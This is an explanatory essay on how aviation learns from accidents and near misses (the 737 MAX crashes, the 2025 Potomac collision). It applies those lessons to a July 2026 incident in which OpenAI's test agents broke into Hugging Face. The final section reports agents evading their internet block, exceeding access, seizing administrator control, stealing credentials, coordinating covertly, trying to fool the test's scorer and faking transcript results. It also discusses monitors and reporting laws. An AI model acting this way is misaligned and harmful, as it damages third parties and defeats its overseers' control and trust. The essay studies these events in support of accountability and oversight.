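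In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with public safety and criticised them for concluding, after the first crash, that Boeing had broken no certification rules. The committee's senior Republicans were more forgiving. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they stressed that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine. These positions are compatible, and together they suggest that following the rules was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

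In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's investigators criticised Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about pilots and its silence about MCAS. They also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, that Lion Air had kept incomplete records of the previous day's trouble, and that the crew had not managed the emergency well. Ethiopian investigators singled out faulty aircraft systems in their interim report of March 2020, according to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

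For its estimate, the FAA had to predict how the crews actually flying the MAX would respond, including any who were poorly trained or overwhelmed by alarms. The estimate is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that better flying might have saved both aircraft.

The first crash exposed the fault in the software, and the second showed that a directive to pilots was not an adequate substitute for repairing it. Neither the FAA nor Boeing needed a second crash to discover that weakness, because Boeing could have investigated it after its simulator test in 2012.

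### Three days in March

After the Ethiopian crash, some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the MAX because the two accidents looked alike. Senior officials waited for data linking the two. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023) describes the inspector general's account of the delay. On 12 March an engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days.

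For a fleet of 387 aircraft, the December assumptions would have given a chance of about 0.7%. If half of crews failed instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give 29%, close to the engineer's figure.

The FAA told Fox Business that it had completed a new risk analysis on 12 March and that its staff had worked overnight on satellite data (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). But the inspector general found that the engineer's analysis was never completed or reviewed by managers, for lack of detailed flight data. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, the last major regulator to do so, according to the Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

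If the 25% estimate was right, waiting three days carried roughly a 1.4% chance of another crash. The four months before that mattered far more, because they ended with the second crash.

### The race between the fix and the next failure

The learning loop protects people from a repeat accident only if the fix reaches the aircraft before the fault strikes again. If dangerous failures happen at random at a steady rate $\lambda$, and the fix takes time $T$, the chance that the fix arrives first is:

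$$P(\text{fix arrives first}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A 25% chance of a crash in 60 days is equivalent to a rate of about 0.0048 crashes a day. At that rate, if the fleet kept flying, the chance of a crash would be 18% over the next six weeks, 64% over seven months and 97% over two years. A fast investigation therefore cannot make up for a slow repair unless regulators reduce the danger in the meantime.

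The directive was an attempt to do this, but Boeing added to the danger by delivering nearly 150 new aircraft between the two crashes, increasing the fleet by more than 60%. Grounding the fleet would have eliminated the risk of another crash in service, however long the repair took.

In late November, Boeing forecast that the fix would take about six weeks, which would have meant finalising it in January 2019, two months before the Ethiopian crash. The FAA expected the fix by July, but did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, with software that compared both sensors and shut MCAS off if they disagreed. Part of the delay came from the much broader review that followed the second crash, so the original software change might have been ready sooner. But the case for continued flying depended on a forecast of when an unfinished repair would be ready, and such forecasts are uncertain.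 The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Congress did not change the law until December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The Senate Commerce Committee later asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to check whether the FAA was complying with the reforms. The inspector general's 2023 review of the FAA's risk assessments, summarised by the news site HSToday, found that the FAA still lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had gone more than a decade without updating its guidance on assessing risk after an accident.

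The MAX has since needed another interim measure while Boeing works on a permanent software update. After bird strikes on two aircraft in 2023, investigators found that a device meant to protect a damaged engine could let smoke into the cockpit or cabin. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the NTSB warned in June 2025 that crews might not fully understand the hazard. An inspector general's audit in April 2026 found that the FAA's review board had not fully resolved several of the investigators' concerns. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that the inspector general urged the FAA to track the update's schedule closely and make sure pilots were informed and trained.

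## The 2025 Potomac collision: can aviation learn from near misses instead?

Before both the Lion Air crash and the DC-10 crash near Paris, another crew had the same fault on their aircraft and landed safely. Aviation's main answer to the charge of tombstone safety is to learn from events like these, before anyone dies. Since the 1970s airlines and regulators have built reporting schemes, monitoring programmes and management systems to do this. Several of them already held evidence of danger beside Washington's Reagan National Airport when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there over the Potomac River on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard.

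### The warning that stayed inside United

TWA 514 hit a Virginia mountain on its way into Dulles airport in December 1974. The NTSB learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same about six weeks earlier. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* describes both flights. Each crew received clearance for the approach while still far out, and took it as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet until much closer to the airport. The United pilots missed the mountain, landed, studied the chart again and realised their mistake.

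United had just set up a programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots used it. The airline then warned its other pilots that, once cleared for the approach, they were generally responsible for their own altitude. But Jackman (2016), in *NASA’s ASRS Marking 40 Years*, recounts that United had no way to share what it knew with TWA.

The warning did reach part of the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that the agency was notified, while the FAA says that United contacted its tower at Dulles but saw no need to take the matter further. Both accounts can be true if United told the tower and nobody told headquarters. The contact led to a local understanding that controllers would not give this clearance until an aircraft was about 30 nautical miles out, and would watch its descent on radar unless they had more urgent work. Six weeks later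 a controller cleared TWA 514 at 44 miles, and nobody watched it descend.

In 1975 the FAA responded to the crash by announcing the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating the following April. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report mistakes and hazards voluntarily and confidentially. The FAA pays for the system and gives people who report limited immunity from its penalties, but NASA collects and analyses the reports, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could penalise them. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

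### Recordings, shared data and safety management

Flight-data monitoring can reveal problems that nobody noticed or chose to report. Airlines collect recordings from ordinary flights and search them for events such as unusually steep approaches or collision warnings. Many airlines also contribute recordings and pilots' reports to a shared programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), so that airlines can learn from each other's near misses.

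A safety management system is supposed to turn this information into decisions. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists the four parts in ICAO's standard. *Safety policy* sets out who is responsible. *Safety risk management* means assessing hazards and choosing remedies, and *safety assurance* means checking whether the remedies work. *Safety promotion* covers training and communication. The FAA requires airlines to have such a system, and its own Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, has one too.

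### Do airlines learn from near misses?

On the twentieth anniversary of its reporting system, NASA declared that the system had saved lives "without any doubt". The evidence was mostly a list of outputs, including more than 338,000 processed reports and 2,500 alert messages. By 2016, NASA had issued over 6,200 alerts, about one for every 220 reports (NASA, 2016). These figures suggest that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevented.

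US airline flying became much safer over the same decades, and Voss credited the voluntary programmes with part of that. But the FAA credits the ground warning devices it required after the TWA crash, and their successors, with helping to cut the rate of crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. Because changes that large took place at the same time, the overall accident rate can't show how much reporting contributed.

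Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined the question more directly. They analyzed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007, covering 64 carriers according to Newswise. They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, with fixed effects, which compare each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines don't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

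Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for learning from a near miss: it has to fall into a recognised category, and people have to know that this category has caused accidents before. If that is right, learning from near misses still depends partly on crashes, because airlines learn from crashes which near misses to take seriously. The study's data end in 2007, so they don't show how well newer programmes work. Madsen told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

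A near miss can even make people less careful. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur then underestimate the danger and take more risk, according to their abstract in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Georgetown's example is Southwest Flight 1455, whose pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000. That kind of approach seemed safe because it had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station.

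People who take near misses seriously may still disagree about what they mean. During one month at four airports, radar and other sensors recorded taxiing aircraft within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and 6 times in Minneapolis. The researchers asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft close together. Georgetown University puts Atlanta's rate 31% above Minneapolis's. But dividing the events by the number of times aircraft came near each other gives about 8 per 100,000 in Atlanta and 9 in Minneapolis. Memphis, with only five events, has the highest rate of the four by that measure, at 30.

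### The collision

NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's full analysis of the Potomac collision in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. PSA Airlines was flying American Airlines Flight 5342 from Wichita. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the pilots to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The approach to runway 33 passed over Helicopter Route 4, which followed the river's east bank.

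A helicopter on that part of the route was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. At 200 feet directly over the bank, it would pass only about 75 feet beneath an airliner on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank if it drifted west over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, though three pilots from the Army battalion involved had assumed that its altitudes kept them apart.

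That left the pilots to avoid each other by eye. The Army crew was on a training evaluation with night vision goggles. When the controller told them about the jet, it was about 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, which would make the helicopter crew responsible for staying clear. The controller agreed. Army pilots sometimes gave this answer before they had found the traffic, and the NTSB thought this instructor had probably picked up the habit.

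The controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button, which blocked most of the message. The jet's warning system had announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It could not issue climb commands because its designers had disabled them close to the ground to avoid false alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about a second before impact, and the helicopter crew apparently never saw the jet.

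### What the records contained

Investigators found evidence of the danger in many databases, which used different definitions of "too close". Two of the counts below happen to be 85. One is the number of pilots' reports over nearly five years, and the other is the number of serious encounters found in position data.

| Event near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot reported a close call between an airplane and a helicopter | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |
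| Airliner's warning system told its pilots to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214, or about 390 a month |
| Serious encounter: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85, or about 2 a month |
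| Helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067, or 65.6 a month |
| Helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348, or 5.6 a month |

(The monthly averages in the last two rows match the totals only if about 62 of the 86 months had usable data.)

In March 2025, the NTSB reported 15,214 encounters, 85 of them serious. Most of the 15,214 were not near misses in the usual sense, because a nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet and a helicopter pilot who keeps an airliner in sight may safely and legally pass much closer than that. But the encounters show how heavily the airport relied on pilots seeing each other.

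The pilots' 85 reports understate the problem because they came from only one of several reporting systems. Controllers and others filed reports elsewhere, and the NTSB concluded that there were more than 18 reported close calls a year. Radar records also showed that helicopters often exceeded the altitude limit. According to Price, 49% of those on Route 4 did so at least once.

### Why nobody moved the route

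Without a common definition of a close encounter, the FAA could not easily tell whether Washington was more dangerous than other airports or getting worse. Price reports that the first estimates investigators received after the collision conflicted with later ones.

The FAA had software, called ARIA, that searched position data for risky operations. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff used judgment to review these cases, looking mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Visual separation helps explain the mismatch, because it allowed a helicopter to pass very near an airliner without breaking a rule.

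The people who might have acted on the data often had no access to it. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and collision warnings, sometimes months late, but could not see the FAA's position data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for information. A helicopter without a collision warning system could set off an airliner's alarm without its own pilot finding out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms.

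The Army also didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters. Doing so could have revealed how often they flew too high. Its reporting system contained no reports of near midair collisions in the Washington area. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Homendy reported that Army pilots generally felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, so fear doesn't explain the missing reports.

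At the airport, by contrast, some people had understood the danger for years. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 collision. Tower controllers formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, but it was not adopted, and they could not recall senior managers explaining why. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground movement and were not part of the chart's specification.

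The FAA's procedures called for an annual review of every helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce records of any such reviews for Washington. In 2021 the GAO called on the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with the area's helicopter operators. When the collision happened, there was still no formal process for sharing information about route traffic or potential conflicts.

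The NTSB traced much of this inaction to a poor safety culture in the Air Traffic Organization. Controllers felt pressure to keep traffic moving and talked of having to "just make it work". They were comfortable filing reports, and submitted 520 about the airport through one confidential programme between 2011 and 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she retired. At its hearing, the NTSB separated FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

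The rules also had a gap. Federal regulations require an airline that finds a hazard through its safety management system to notify anyone involved who could address it. But the FAA's order on identifying hazards at its own towers did not require managers to involve outside operators.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause, in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, reflects this history. It begins with the FAA's placement of the route so close to a runway approach. It also lists the agency's failure to review its routes and data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The helicopter crew's failure to see and avoid the jet and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters come later.

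### Could the near misses have justified action?

In defence of the FAA, the danger looks clearer now than it did before the accident. The airport had thousands of encounters and no collision, which a busy manager could take as proof that visual separation worked. But the FAA's radar data allowed a rough estimate of the risk. Encounters within 1,000 feet were 11.7 times as common as encounters within 500 feet. If the number kept falling by the same factor each time the distance halved, the monthly number within $d$ feet would be:

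$$N(d) \approx 5.6\left(\frac{d}{500}\right)^{3.55}$$

This gives one encounter within 125 feet about every two years, and one within 62.5 feet, roughly the distance at which the two aircraft could touch, about every 24 years. The estimate is crude because it extends a trend from only two points and ignores pilots who swerve at the last moment, so the true figure could easily be ten years or sixty. Any of these figures would have justified a close look at a route under an airliner's approach path.

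The FAA's only validated way to estimate the danger of fuel tank explosions was to count them. Near misses made a better estimate possible before the Potomac collision. Cost is also a weaker excuse in this case. At the current value of a statistical life, 67 deaths every 24 years amount to an expected loss of about $40 million a year, and moving a helicopter route requires no new equipment on aircraft. It does inconvenience police, medical and military helicopters, which is why the NTSB wanted the FAA to provide an alternative.

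The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urged it to restrict the route and 44 days after the collision. It had restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. Controllers had been proposing a change to that stretch since the 2013 near miss.

The case therefore doesn't refute the idea of learning from near misses. Madsen and colleagues' research suggests that organisations overlook near misses whose danger isn't obvious, but the danger of a midair collision is obvious to everyone in aviation. The controllers recognised the hazard, located it and proposed a workable remedy. They couldn't change the route themselves, and nobody who could was obliged to act on their proposal or explain a refusal. The Dulles tower's informal promise to United in 1974 had the same weakness. Better data would have strengthened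 the controllers' case, but they would still have needed someone with a duty to decide it.

Some of the failure came earlier, though. PSA and the Army could not have acted on encounters they didn't know about, so a duty to act would have helped them little without wider access to the data.

### Fifty recommendations and the ROTOR Act

On 27 January 2026 the NTSB made 50 new safety recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of close encounters, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. It also asked for an independent review of the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture. In December 2025 the FAA had announced that it would replace its separate safety management systems with a single agency-wide system.

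The most contested recommendation concerns a technology called ADS-B. Since 2020, aircraft in busy airspace have generally had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In, which receives these signals and can show pilots the traffic around them, remains optional. The NTSB had recommended wider use of ADS-B In before the collision. In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA told the board that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more "at this time".

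Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable by September 2026. That rating covers slow action and inadequate alternatives as well as refusal. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, although a senior FAA official had supported the idea at the NTSB's hearing. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. The FAA also told the board that it was reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities and had finished in four.

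Homendy told Shepardson that ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The airliner's figure is the stronger argument for ADS-B In, because the airliner didn't have it and its pilots' actual warning came about 40 seconds later. The helicopter pilots already had tablets that could display ADS-B traffic, and the 48-second figure comes from a simulation of the tablets' software. The pilots were probably too busy to look at the tablets, and they would not have heard any sound from them over the noise. The NTSB has therefore asked for displays with audible alerts.

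Families of the victims lobbied Congress for a mandate. The Senate unanimously passed one, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. In the House, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a broader bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. Negotiators agreed on the civilian provisions in November and then spent several more weeks on the military ones.

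On 7 December 2026, the leaders of four congressional committees announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The compromise would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026), about six years after the collision. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that it would cover civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for high-security missions. Congress had not yet voted on the compromise when its sponsors announced it, and they expected to attach it to a large year-end package, most likely a bill to fund the government.

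## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: an AI failure that could be investigated

The controllers at Reagan National had evidence of a danger and a remedy for it, but nobody was required to respond to them. AI companies have even fewer obligations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools. Nobody was hurt and Hugging Face recovered, so people could study the failure, though how much they could study depended largely on what OpenAI chose to allow.

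### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, without the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents turned an internal software service into a message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent organised others, giving them hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on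 Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents had found a way within four hours to produce the correct answer to any task without attacking anyone. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

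In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models wanted the test's solutions, and its technical report five weeks later still described an attempt to steal them. Some agents did want solutions, but the outside investigators found that curiosity about the scorer was the most common motive. The difference affects the remedy, because guarding the answers more closely would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to falsify the record of how they got them.

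### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report gives a long list of precursors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get around its internet block and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
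| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents using the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the software service; responders find that agents had taken administrator control and shut the service off |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closes the known security holes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
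| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

The repairs of early July resemble the Comet modifications after the Elba crash, except that de Havilland's engineers had guarded against the wrong causes, whereas OpenAI closed holes that agents had used. But OpenAI did not correct the behaviour that had led the agents to those holes, and they found others within days of the restart. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board, although other staff had seen it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

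An ignored precursor may also do more damage in AI than in aviation. A crack in one aircraft does not spread to the next one built, but the research agents that led the attack had trained during the weeks when the unauthorised message board was open. In one of the training runs behind their model, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. The company attributes this habit to deliberate training in teamwork, so the board may have contributed little. If it did contribute, leaving it open helped to cause the later failure.

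### How the attack ended

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and OpenAI learned that it was responsible only while investigating the attack on its own systems.

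OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and disclosed the break-in on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but six days later it found one more version still running.

### What evidence survived

Besides the 70,000 messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR's staff could therefore read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, whereas the engineers at Farnborough had to work out from smears of paint which part of Yoke Peter broke first. However, a model's written reasoning may not always be a true account.

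However, the agents had tried to tamper with this evidence, a problem air crash investigators seldom face. At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator control of the message board's host system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, but Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy much.

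Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the attack. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

They also could not repeat the failure. At Farnborough, Hall's staff tested another Comet in a tank until it failed. The closest equivalent would have been to give the main research model similar tasks in a sealed environment, but OpenAI had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from use, even by its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the impossible tasks had caused the behaviour or only encouraged it.

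### Who investigated, and on what terms

Hugging Face investigated with outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI with the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood, which sent three investigators. Their visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice, and they spent six days at its offices. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and OpenAI gave them much more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

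OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the precursors in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The terms of the investigation also excluded the company's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except its general scope and terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted worrying that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this "impacted judgment calls" about the drafting and redactions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot decline to be investigated.

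Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an inquiry focused on model behaviour risks helping the company defend itself, by drawing attention away from management's decisions. The terms of METR's investigation had this weakness. OpenAI's own report partly makes up for it by disclosing the 27 June advice to let the test continue and the 7 July restart. But the report does not explain how managers reached those decisions, and House members complained in a letter released by Rep. Casar's office that OpenAI had not published the logs.

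### Who could order a change

OpenAI made the changes itself. It cut its research systems' outside connections and separated high-risk tests from the rest of its network. It also expanded automated monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

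OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. The terms of the outside investigation also did not allow the investigators to check OpenAI's claim. OpenAI has promised more tests of its models' behaviour as well, but these will be less informative if the models detect that they are being tested.

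One repair did reach other companies. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the software service, and helped test the patches. Software companies have long shared security fixes this way, much as Boeing sends bulletins to airlines. Other AI developers could read what OpenAI had learned about impossible tasks and persistent agents, but no American regulator could order them to act on it.

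Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two House members introduced a bill to create such a power. The bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). This power is closer to grounding a fleet than to issuing an ordinary airworthiness directive, because it covers emergencies and not the routine correction of known faults.

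Other officials could only ask questions or go to court. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told the company in August to preserve its records. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes 16 questions from Senator Josh Hawley, who thought it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of four states, including California. A public interest law group sued in September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the case meritless.

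*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The events of 27 June and 5 July strengthen the case, because by then OpenAI had traced a security alert to the test and found that agents had seized administrator control. It is harder to say whether anyone should have foreseen an attack on another company. A ruling against OpenAI could force it to change, and would warn its competitors without binding them.

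### Cases that came out late

After the break-in, OpenAI searched for other cases. On 28 July it disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked for a full list.

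One earlier case also involved Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task used exposed access tokens belonging to its users to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. It described the episode in its technical report on 26 August, three months later.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack much faster, a day after establishing it. By then Hugging Face had announced that somebody had attacked it, so the public was looking for a culprit. Two cases cannot prove that this is why OpenAI disclosed faster. If OpenAI found the May activity only during its later review of old records, part of the delay was because it did not yet know about the activity. But a duty to report matters most for episodes like the one in May, when the company may be the only one that knows anything has happened.

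### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Reporting duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
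| Main events covered | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model files; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Close to California's list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days |

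The Hugging Face break-in fits these laws poorly. It injured nobody, so California law would not count it as a loss of control. Deception must be reported there only if a model uses it against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify records, but to fool an automated scorer, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that California did not require a report.

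The European law does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, played a small part, so it is also unclear whether the European law applies to the break-in.

American aviation law covers many more near misses. An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands unharmed. It must also preserve the wreckage and recordings. The NTSB then decides whether to investigate and publishes what it finds. New York's AI law shortens the reporting deadline, but none of the three AI laws creates an independent body to investigate incidents and publish its findings. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an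 anonymised annual summary.

The European Union has the strongest powers to act after it receives a report. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order is equivalent to an airworthiness directive. However, the Commission is both regulator and investigator, an arrangement that the US Congress ended for aviation in 1974.

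The United States has no such duty at the federal level. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had notified federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Proposals for an AI accident board

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, says voluntary company reports have "proven insufficient", according to LawAI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes a proposal by Arnold and a colleague for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel evidence. This investigator could have examined the May precursors and OpenAI's safeguards without the company's consent.

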